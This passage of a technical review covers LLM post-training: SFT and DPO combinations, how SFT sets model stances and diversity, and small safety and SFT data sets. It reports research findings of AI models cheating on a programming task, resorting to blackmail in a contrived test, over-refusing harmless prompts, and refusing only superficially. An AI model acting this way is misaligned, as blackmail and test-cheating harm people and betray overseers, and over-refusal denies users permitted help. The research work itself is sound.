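They trained Llama-3-8B with LoRA, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers for DPO, and instruction data written by GPT-4 for SFT. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with answers from the preference dataset. These are the results when both losses had equal weight:

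| Method | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| Weighted sum | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| ALRIGHT | 72.7% | 85.8% |
| MAXRIGHT | 73.4% | 86.1% |

The gains in win rate were also large at the two other weightings, where ALRIGHT beat the sequence by 28 and 31 points. MMLU scores changed much less, and each algorithm scored slightly below the sequence at one of the three weightings. The weighted sum increased running time by up to 58%, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added very little.

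How much this matters for the usual order depends on which stage came last in the sequential runs. In experiments on a smaller model, Pythia-1B, DPO came first. If the Llama runs did the same, the sequential model finished by learning the style of the GPT-4 instruction data, while the win rate measured its answers to prompts from the preference data. A developer who finishes with DPO would have less of a problem with forgotten preferences but more reason to check what the model has lost from SFT.

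*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports that RL after SFT mainly recovers performance that SFT had damaged on unfamiliar problems, and that it can't do so if SFT ran for too long. This fits the evidence on over-trained SFT checkpoints and favours a shorter first stage over joint training.

ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT still need a full SFT dataset. They change when the model sees each demonstration, which saves compute compared with the weighted sum but does not reduce annotation.

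### One loss for both jobs

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the separate SFT stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) first fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the preferred answers from a preference dataset. The rejected answers also became more likely, because SFT teaches the model about dialogue in general and does not penalise them. ORPO therefore adds a mild penalty for the rejected answer to the SFT loss.

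ORPO first computes a length-adjusted probability for each answer, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and then converts it to odds:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big),\qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{1-P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

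The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, averaged over its tokens. The second term falls as the odds of the preferred answer rise relative to those of the rejected one. The loss needs no reference model, so each batch takes half as many forward passes as in DPO.

Most of ORPO's training signal comes from the SFT term. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral-7B. If both answers have a length-adjusted probability of 0.5, the SFT term pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up with a strength of 1. The odds term adds 0.1 to that push and pushes the rejected answer down with a strength of 0.1, so ORPO raises the preferred answer 11 times as strongly as it lowers the rejected one. The SFT term also discourages likelihood displacement, because it grows whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely.

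ORPO skips the SFT stage but still uses demonstrations, because it treats every preferred answer as one. Its main training set, UltraFeedback, has about 64,000 prompts, so the model trains on tens of thousands of demonstrations. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares many preference losses in a common framework, groups ORPO with CPO because both include an SFT term and have no reference model.

The fairest comparisons used OPT models and the same preference data for both methods. One group trained with ORPO. The other had one pass of SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO. A separate reward model judged which answers were better, and these are ORPO's win rates:

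| Model size | Helpful and harmless data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO did worse or about as well with the smaller models and better with the largest. Its advantage looked even greater on the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, where it scored 6.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 0.8% for SFT followed by DPO. But the two-stage baseline may have been weak. On Llama-2-7B, the same recipe produced answers that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate, although other developers have successfully trained that model in stages.

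The result on Mistral-7B is more informative because it compares ORPO with *Zephyr*, a carefully tuned two-stage model. ORPO scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and the final version of *Zephyr* scored 11.0%, each with a standard error of about one point, so they effectively tied. But *Zephyr* had also trained on about 200,000 dialogues in its SFT stage. A developer who already has tens of thousands of preference pairs may not need separate instruction data to do well on this kind of test.

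For a given prompt, the ORPO models' answers varied less than the DPO models', especially with Phi-2. That could be a disadvantage if online RL comes next.

### Training in parallel and merging

PAFT separates the stages completely. Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAFT*, trained one LoRA adapter with SFT and another with DPO, both from the same base model, then combined the two sets of weight changes:

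$$\theta_{\mathrm{merge}}=f(\theta_{\mathrm{base}},\ \delta_{\mathrm{SFT}},\ \delta_{\mathrm{DPO}})$$

Each $\delta$ is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights, and $f$ is a merging method. Task arithmetic adds the changes to the base weights. TIES keeps only the largest changes, picks the dominant sign for each weight and averages the changes that have that sign.

Merging can fail when both adapters change the same weight in different ways. DPO left most weights almost unchanged but SFT did not, so Pentyala and colleagues added a penalty to the SFT loss:

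$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\lambda\,\|\delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}\|_1$$

The added penalty is proportional to the total size of the changes, and it pushed more than 90% of them close to zero. The researchers say they don't know why DPO leaves most changes close to zero without a penalty. Part of the reason is probably that they used *Zephyr*'s training settings, which set a much lower learning rate for DPO than for SFT.

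Both adapters also used the same full-sized datasets as *Zephyr*. The next table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and mathematics. For the merged models, it shows the best of five merging methods.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 60.7 | 62.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| SFT with the penalty, then DPO | 63.9 | 58.9 |
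| Parallel, merged | 64.7 | 65.8 |
| Parallel with the penalty, merged | 65.2 | 66.3 |

With the penalty, all five merging methods beat sequential training on both models, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best method. Without the penalty, the choice of method matters a lot. Merging with TIES gave Mistral a score of 58.9, below the untuned base model's 60.9.

The large gap on Llama is probably misleading. Running DPO after SFT lowered Llama's average by almost 4 points, which suggests that settings chosen for Mistral did not suit Llama. Mistral gives the better estimate of the gain from parallel training, which was 1.4 points over sequential training when both used the penalty.

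Even on Mistral, DPO alone scored 63.3, so adding SFT in parallel gained only about 2 points. In five of the six benchmarks, the model chooses between given answers, and DPO without SFT can do well on those. *Zephyr*'s DPO-only model performed poorly in conversation, where it had to write its own answers. Pentyala and colleagues also tested conversation on AlpacaEval and reported strong results, but those merged models started from other models whose names suggest earlier merging or fine-tuning.

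PAFT is therefore the closest test of truly independent stages, but it provides little evidence about how many demonstrations a developer needs. It lets two teams work at the same time and replace one adapter without retraining the other, but it makes maintenance harder. Pentyala and colleagues warn that fixing a fault by running SFT on the merged model may cause new forgetting, and that the alternative is to train another adapter and merge again.

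### SFT as learning an implicit reward

In DPO, a policy's implicit reward for an answer is $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and training widens the gap in that reward between the preferred and rejected answers. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT also learns an implicit reward.

They start from the problem of imitating an expert while paying a KL penalty for leaving the base model. They rewrite this as a search for a reward function, replace the reward with the implicit one, and measure the mismatch with the expert by total variation distance. With terms they treat as constant left out, the model then has to maximise

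$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term doesn't depend on the weights being trained. Removing it leaves the SFT objective, multiplied by beta. SFT therefore raises the implicit reward of demonstrations, while DPO raises the implicit reward of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

The derivation has a gap because its total variation step holds only for rewards between −½ and ½, and nothing in SFT keeps the implicit reward in that range. The unification is also weaker than it sounds. Every policy is optimal for some reward, so any training method can be described as a search over implicit rewards. The unification doesn't make demonstrations and preference pairs interchangeable. The "expert" in the theory is the set of demonstrations.

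The theory does make a useful prediction. Since the reference term disappears from SFT's gradient, nothing holds the model near the base model, and Wang and colleagues suggest using a lower learning rate to compensate. They also derived two SFT losses that keep some restraint, based on other measures of mismatch called Pearson and squared Hellinger. All versions used 200,000 dialogues for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length:

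| SFT version | Llama-3-8B, after SFT | After DPO | Mistral-7B, after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual learning rate | 5.8% | 17.3% | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Lower learning rate | 6.3% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Pearson loss | 5.1% | 20.1% | 6.2% | 23.1% |
| Squared Hellinger loss | 4.8% | 19.6% | 6.5% | 23.6% |

The two new losses gave slightly weaker SFT models than the lower learning rate did, but slightly better final models. The earlier finding that the best SFT score can be a poor guide to the final result therefore extends to DPO. The differences on Llama are under one point, too small to rely on. The 6-point gain from the lower learning rate on Mistral is more convincing, but the models trained at the usual rate were another team's published checkpoints, so other differences in training may have contributed.

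### Joint training against the ordinary sequence

Wang and colleagues tried training SFT and DPO together, which should work if both learn implicit rewards. They first added the two losses, with a weight that adjusted during training, and got poor results at every setting. They then split both datasets into four parts and alternated between SFT and DPO. The win rate was 8.1%, 11.9%, 13.3% and 5.0% after the four DPO parts, and about 5% after each SFT part. The ordinary sequence of SFT followed by DPO did better on both base models.

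This conflicts with the success of ALRIGHT, which also alternates. One difference is that ALRIGHT can switch losses after a single update, which leaves little time for training on one loss to undo progress on the other, while Wang and colleagues trained on a quarter of the data before switching. Switching frequency doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues' combined loss failed when Fernando and colleagues' weighted sum worked. The two teams used different data and judged the models against different answers, so the conflict remains unresolved.

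ORPO's later results are also mixed. Wang and colleagues list AlpacaEval 2 scores for ORPO from an earlier paper, 14.7% on Llama-3-8B and 12.2% on Mistral-7B. SFT followed by DPO at the usual learning rate scored higher, at 17.3% and 15.6% respectively, but Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

Developers still train in stages. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as coordinated pipelines. It says that SFT can make useful behaviour reachable, while preference optimisation on stored pairs usually adjusts behaviour the model can already reach. On this account, SFT has a limited job, and a developer can look for the point at which it is done.

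Wang and colleagues ran DPO from SFT checkpoints saved at different points. The final win rate rose quickly over the first SFT steps and then levelled off. They judge that SFT had brought the implicit reward into a reasonable range by step 150. At 128 dialogues per step, that is 19,200 dialogues, less than a tenth of the SFT set.

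## What does the instruction stage decide about a model's values?

SFT largely determines which side a model takes on issues such as immigration and abortion, even when developers collected the demonstrations for other reasons. Benchmark scores and win rates don't measure these positions, and ordinary preference data usually changes them less than SFT does. A very small SFT set could therefore let a handful of examples shape a model's opinions, although the main experiments used much larger sets.

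### Measuring a stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances through both stages of training. They started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 value-related prompts from people in 75 countries. They rephrased the prompts as questions, removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

At each checkpoint, the model answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's value on a topic $T$ is the average probability of each stance $s$:

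$$v_s(T)=\frac{1}{250}\sum_{q=1}^{50}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_s(q,i)$$

Here $p_s(q,i)$ is the probability GPT-4o gives to stance $s$ for the model's $i$-th answer to question $q$ on that topic. The drift magnitude is the change in one of the three probabilities between two checkpoints. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, its drift magnitude is 0.15. The drift time is the fraction of training before a probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

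GPT-4o's labels seem reliable. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label on 93% of 25,000 answers.

A model's stated opinion doesn't always predict what it will do. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked models whether they agreed with hateful claims, and even a model with no safety training gave safe answers. The same models still produced unsafe text when told to write an argument for such a claim.

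### How far SFT moves the answers

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They updated every weight and made three passes over one of two datasets. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca has about 47,000 machine-written ones.

The same base model expressed different opinions depending on which of the two datasets it was trained on. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

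The models picked up the leaning of their training data. Among the examples related to the test topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the team examined, 62% resembled refusals, probably inherited from GPT-3.5, and the rest discussed the topic evenly, so much of the "neutral" value was a tendency to decline to answer.

The results show that stances settle early in a long SFT run, with a drift time of just 0.09 on WildChat. They don't show what the first thousand demonstrations do, because the first checkpoints came too late. On WildChat, the team saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps, with 128 examples per step, so the model had already trained on 64,000 examples by the first one. On Alpaca, the first checkpoint came after 12,800 examples.

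### What ordinary preference pairs change

The team then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with about 61,000 pairs each. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO with no reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks for a margin $\gamma$ between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

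Beta has no reference model to act on here and only scales the difference.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation causes "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that. These are the changes in the probability of a supportive answer:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
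| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

None of these matches the 0.38 shift from SFT on WildChat, but SimPO's effect on immigration is slightly larger than the 0.15 from SFT on Alpaca. DPO barely changed support on two of the topics, yet it cut neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three. It would be fairer to say that the effects of preference optimisation are smaller than SFT's largest effects.

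A good explanation for the smaller shifts is that, in most pairs from both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in things like length, tone or writing style. DPO teaches a model very little about a feature that both answers share, whether a format or an opinion.

### Pairs that take opposite sides

To test this explanation, the team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, one supporting a position and one opposing it. Some runs used preference data that marked the supporting answer as preferred, and others used data that marked the opposing answer as preferred.

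The next table averages the published changes over all 11 topics for the 3B Llama model after SFT on WildChat:

| Method | Rise in support when pairs favour support | Rise in opposition when pairs favour opposition |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 |

DPO with fewer than 10,000 pairs could undo much of what 256,000 demonstrations had established. The effect was largest on abortion, where support rose by 0.84 or opposition by 0.90, depending on how the pairs were labelled. Most of either increase replaced neutral answers, so DPO mainly added a stance where the model had expressed none. On climate change, though, the pairs favouring opposition also cut existing support by 0.40.

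Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances that SFT already favours but only partly moves a model towards stances that SFT doesn't favour. The averages above don't show that pattern, since opposition rose at least as much as support.

Their comparison of methods is also hard to interpret. They attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. But they trained DPO with 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of the difference.

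PPO had a much larger effect on the models tuned on Alpaca. In the published figures, opposing pairs raised opposition by an average of 0.36 with PPO and 0.27 with DPO. The paper prints identical drift magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models in this setting, so at least one set is probably a mistake. I would trust any ranking of the algorithms less than the finding that preference pairs move opinions much further when the two answers disagree.

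### The same pattern in Gemini

There is some evidence that SFT has a similar influence in a much larger system. In an informal 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through all the later stages.

The SFT-only models behaved much like the production models. The tests covered moral dilemmas, unsafe answers, refusals of harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task, and the team also compared the models' answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The team had not expected the result and doesn't claim it holds for other model families.

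The comparison used Gemini's full SFT mixture, so it isn't direct evidence about a small one. Preference training could also still matter. If an earlier model wrote some of the demonstrations, anything it learned from preferences could reach the new model through SFT.

### The weight of one demonstration

If SFT sets a model's stances and later training seldom moves them, each demonstration has more influence when the set is small. Suppose 2% of the demonstrations touch on a contested topic and two thirds of those are supportive. A random sample of 50,000 demonstrations contains about 1,000 on the topic, and the standard deviation of the supportive share across samples is about 1.5 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 demonstrations contains only about 20 on the topic, and the standard deviation is about 10.5 points. Two developers drawing small samples from the same source could easily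 end up with models that lean differently on the topic.

This assumes that the model learns its stance from demonstrations on the topic. It may instead generalise from something broader, such as how often the demonstrations refuse. A small set of demonstrations could also change the model so little that it keeps the opinions it learned in pretraining.

Another update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the closest evidence on how much a small group of demonstrations can do. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data for Olmo 3, an open model family, and varied which model had written the answers. They then looked for two of Gemini's traits, which were doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test.

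Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers but not when the team used the original Olmo answers. The researchers then mixed the two sources:

- For the date trait, the important prompts were the 734 where an answer mentioned a date. Gemini's answers to these prompts produced the trait even when all the other answers came from Olmo's data. With the sources reversed, the trait disappeared.
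- For blackmail, 540 prompts with role-play had the same effect. The rate also rose when Gemini's answers replaced Olmo's on just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused.

Deleting the date or role-play prompts had almost no effect. The team suggests that the model still learns the trait from related behaviour in the remaining answers. A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a small SFT set may therefore do better to replace the relevant answers than to remove them.

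These results are preliminary and don't show whether the number of demonstrations or their share of the set matters more. In a set of 1,000, the same share would be 54 role-play prompts.

A direct test would be to train one base model on random samples of 300, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 demonstrations from the same source, with several samples at each size. Each resulting model would then go through the same preference training, with its stances measured after both stages. If each example has more influence in a small set, stances should differ more between models trained on different small samples than between models trained on different large ones, and those differences should remain after preference training. Bhatia and colleagues always used the full SFT sets, and Google DeepMind's experiments on the two traits stopped after SFT, so neither team ran this test.

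### How varied the answers are

A model's stance is an average over many answers, and training can change both that average and how much the answers differ. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), the standard early work on this, compared a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA after SFT with the same model after SFT and PPO, on summarisation and on following instructions.

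The generalisation tests used unfamiliar inputs. For example, models that had learned to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, and models trained on single instructions had to follow several in sequence. GPT-4 compared their answers with reference answers. Models with preference training did better on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less familiar.

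To assess diversity, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and measured how they differed in wording, meaning and logic. Preference training made answers to the same prompt much less varied. On some measures, it also made answers to different prompts more alike.

Since Kirk and colleagues compared preference training with SFT, their result doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, started from the base model instead. They followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 across 15 tasks and measured how far apart 16 answers to the same prompt were in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's diversity:

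| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think version, almost all the loss of diversity came from SFT. The Think demonstrations were reasoning traces from only two models, while the Instruct demonstrations came from a wider mix. Karouzos and colleagues therefore recommend collecting answers from several sources. The comparison isn't a clean test of that advice, because Instruct's SFT began from the Think SFT model and partly reversed that model's loss of diversity.

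On the PRISM prompts, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers sounded alike but often contradicted one another, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or just incoherence. They also can't tell from their measures which viewpoints disappeared.

RL-Zero kept most of its variety but was much less accurate, solving 50–61% of grade-school maths problems compared with 93% for Think. Some of the variety that training removes is wrong answers.

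Both the Think and Instruct versions used more than 2 million demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small SFT stage would preserve more diversity. But it does give a reason to choose carefully who writes a small set. The LIMA team wanted answers in a uniform style. That probably helps a model learn a format from few examples, but it could also narrow the views the model expresses.

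### How few safety demonstrations produce refusals

Bianchi and colleagues varied the number of safety demonstrations from 100 to 2,000, adding them to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca. Each demonstration paired a harmful request with a safe response written by GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon.

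Without the safety examples, 44 of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

Adding more safety data eventually made the model refuse too often. With 2,000 safety demonstrations, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

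Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were less safe when instructed to write a guide to the same thing. A small safety set therefore has to cover the ways people phrase requests as well as the subjects they ask about.

These numbers may not scale down to smaller training sets. Five hundred safety demonstrations are about 2.4% of the combined set, which would be 24 in a set of 1,000. But Bianchi and colleagues always used 20,000 general instructions, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of safety demonstrations from the effect of their share. LIMA's 13 examples in 1,000 left it unreliable on malicious prompts, which suggests that a fixed percentage isn't a safe rule.

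### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Models may need so few examples to learn to refuse because safety training changes little more than how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and called the problem shallow safety alignment. If a model gets past the first few words without refusing, it may continue much as it would have without safety training. The argument resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied to safety.

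We can split the probability of a harmful answer into two parts:

$$P(\text{harmful})=P(\text{compliant opening})\times P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{compliant opening})$$

Suppose a model opens compliantly 90% of the time and then gives a harmful answer in 95% of those cases, so about 86% of its answers are harmful. If training cuts compliant openings to 1% and changes nothing else, only about 1% of answers are harmful, and the model looks safe on an ordinary test. But if something makes the model open compliantly, it will still give a harmful answer 95% of the time.

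Refusal demonstrations mostly teach the model how to start refusing, but not how to recover once it has started a harmful answer. Preference pairs can also fail to teach recovery, because when the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful, DPO can reduce its loss just by making the harmful answer's first words less likely.

More refusals of the same kind may not fix this, and may only add to the exaggerated caution. Demonstrations in which the model starts a bad answer and then corrects it would train the second part directly. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, not adversarial ones, so their figure of 500 to 1,000 demonstrations applies only to ordinary refusals.

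## Does a small first stage work for general-purpose assistants?

A few thousand well-chosen demonstrations followed by DPO can produce a general assistant that does well on chat benchmarks. Developers who also want mathematics, coding, several languages and reliable refusals have often used far more, sometimes around a million. The extra demonstrations improve the SFT model, but it's much less clear that the final model needs them, because developers rarely publish comparisons of final models trained with and without them.

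### Six thousand demonstrations chosen from 300,000

Deita is a good example of a small first stage that works. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started with about 300,000 demonstrations from existing chat datasets and looked for the few thousand most worth keeping.

They trained two scoring models, one for the complexity of an instruction and one for the quality of an answer. To train the scorers, they took 2,000 demonstrations and had ChatGPT rewrite each one five times, making the instruction harder or the answer better each time. ChatGPT then scored all six versions side by side, because it gave most examples similar marks when scoring them one at a time. The team ranked the pool by the product of each demonstration's two scores and selected from the top, skipping any demonstration too similar to one they had already chosen.

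These are the results on Mistral-7B, with *Zephyr* for comparison:

| Training | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, random selection | 10,000 | 0 | 5.89 | 56.9% |
| SFT, Deita selection | 6,000 | 0 | 7.22 | 80.8% |
| SFT, Deita selection | 10,000 | 0 | 7.32 | 81.7% |
| Deita selection, then DPO | 6,000 | 10,000 | 7.55 | 90.1% |
| *Zephyr* (SFT, then DPO) | 200,000 | 60,000 | 7.34 | 90.6% |

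Deita roughly matched *Zephyr* with 3% of the demonstrations and a sixth of the preference pairs. Better demonstrations probably explain the result, since Deita pooled several datasets and kept only the top 2% of examples. Better preference data can't explain it, because Deita's 10,000 pairs were a random sample of *Zephyr*'s.

The table also gives a rough idea of which data to add after the first 6,000 demonstrations. Another 4,000 demonstrations added 0.10 points on MT-Bench and 0.9 on AlpacaEval, while 10,000 preference pairs added 0.33 and 9.3. Per example, the two kinds of data raised MT-Bench scores by about the same amount, but preference pairs raised AlpacaEval scores about four times as much as demonstrations did. These are single runs, so the ratios are approximate.

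This result depends on selecting the demonstrations carefully. Ten thousand demonstrations picked at random from the same pool gave a much weaker model than 6,000 selected ones. A developer therefore can't expect to match Deita's scores by writing 6,000 ordinary demonstrations. Selecting the best 2%, as Deita did, requires a pool 50 times the size of the final set.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of selected demonstrations. Three thousand did about as well on MT-Bench as the full 300,000, and performance rose with more data before declining. Each addition came from further down the ranking, so quality and complexity fell as the set grew. The decline therefore isn't good evidence that large SFT sets are harmful.

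On four multiple-choice benchmarks, Deita with DPO averaged 69.9, compared with 66.4 for *Zephyr*. The comparison doesn't test refusals, other languages or tool use, so a developer who needs those can't conclude that 6,000 demonstrations would be enough.

### A seed set and self-made preference pairs

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used a slightly smaller first stage and had the model create its own preference data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer out of five. This model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a preference pair, unless those averages were equal.

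Training with DPO on 3,964 of these pairs produced a second model. That model wrote and graded answers in the same way, which gave 6,942 pairs for another round of training.

| | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, all categories | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, coding and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
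| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with human rankings when grading | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 13.9% on AlpacaEval 2, and according to Yuan and colleagues its training used more than a million annotations. The self-rewarding model beat that score with under 5,000 seed examples, but its answers had more than doubled in length, and longer answers tend to get better marks. In a small but useful test, the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and again preferred the later models.

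The method did little for mathematics and reasoning. GSM8K accuracy fell slightly in each round, and gains on MT-Bench's reasoning categories were small. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the seed prompts contained too few reasoning tasks, and conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. A model must be able to tell right solutions from wrong ones to make useful preference pairs from them.

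One ablation compared further demonstrations with preference pairs after the seed stage. Adding only the model's own highest-scoring answers as examples to imitate did not help, but training on pairs of good and bad answers did.

The recipe relied on instruction data beyond its seed set. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had been through Meta's full post-training, generated the new prompts in the main experiments, although a further experiment showed that the self-rewarding model could generate them too. Yuan and colleagues also kept a grading example only if its grade agreed with human rankings. They ran the procedure on only one base model and did not evaluate safety.

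*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a later theoretical paper, helps explain why the seed stage matters. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of the loop without a grading prompt, in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model $\pi_t$. That model also serves as the reference. Putting this reward into the closed-form solution for preference optimisation gives

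$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_t(y\mid x)\Big)=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round makes likely answers more likely. Suppose there are only two possible answers and beta is 1, so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. A model that gives the good answer 60% of the time at the start gives it 69% after one round and 84% after two. A model that starts at 40% falls to 31% and then 16%.

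In this version, SFT has to make good answers more likely than bad ones before the loop begins. Yuan and colleagues' method is less restrictive because a model can grade an uncommon answer highly, but it still depends on how good the grading is. The model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time after SFT on ordinary demonstrations alone and 78.7% after training that included the grading examples, so a small amount of SFT data for grading can also be worth including.

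### Can stronger demonstrations replace the second stage?

DPO improved on SFT in both of these recipes, but part of the gain may have come from weak demonstrations. Many public SFT datasets of the time contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the second stage was simply making up for the weaker model's demonstrations.

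The researchers used the same prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, in two ways. In the first, a teacher model answered every prompt, and they trained the base model on all the answers with SFT. In the second, they used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO, with a strong model choosing the better answer in each pair. They chose 10% because Llama 7B improved quickly with the first demonstrations but very little after that.

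When GPT-3.5 wrote the SFT answers and GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs, DPO could raise the AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better on every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and labelled the pairs, SFT followed by DPO had little or no advantage over SFT alone on all the prompts. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. If anything, the test favoured DPO, because the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers.

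The experiment compares two ways of using the same number of teacher answers, so its apparent support for a large first stage is weaker evidence about how many demonstrations are needed. Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model. The teacher therefore wrote an answer to every prompt in both recipes, and the smaller SFT share did not reduce the number of demonstrations.

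Sharma and colleagues explain their result with a simplified problem in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Preference training on the student's own answers can improve the student, but it can't reinforce good answers that the student almost never gives. Imitating the teacher avoids that problem. This explanation can only partly account for the real experiments, because every pair in them included a teacher answer.

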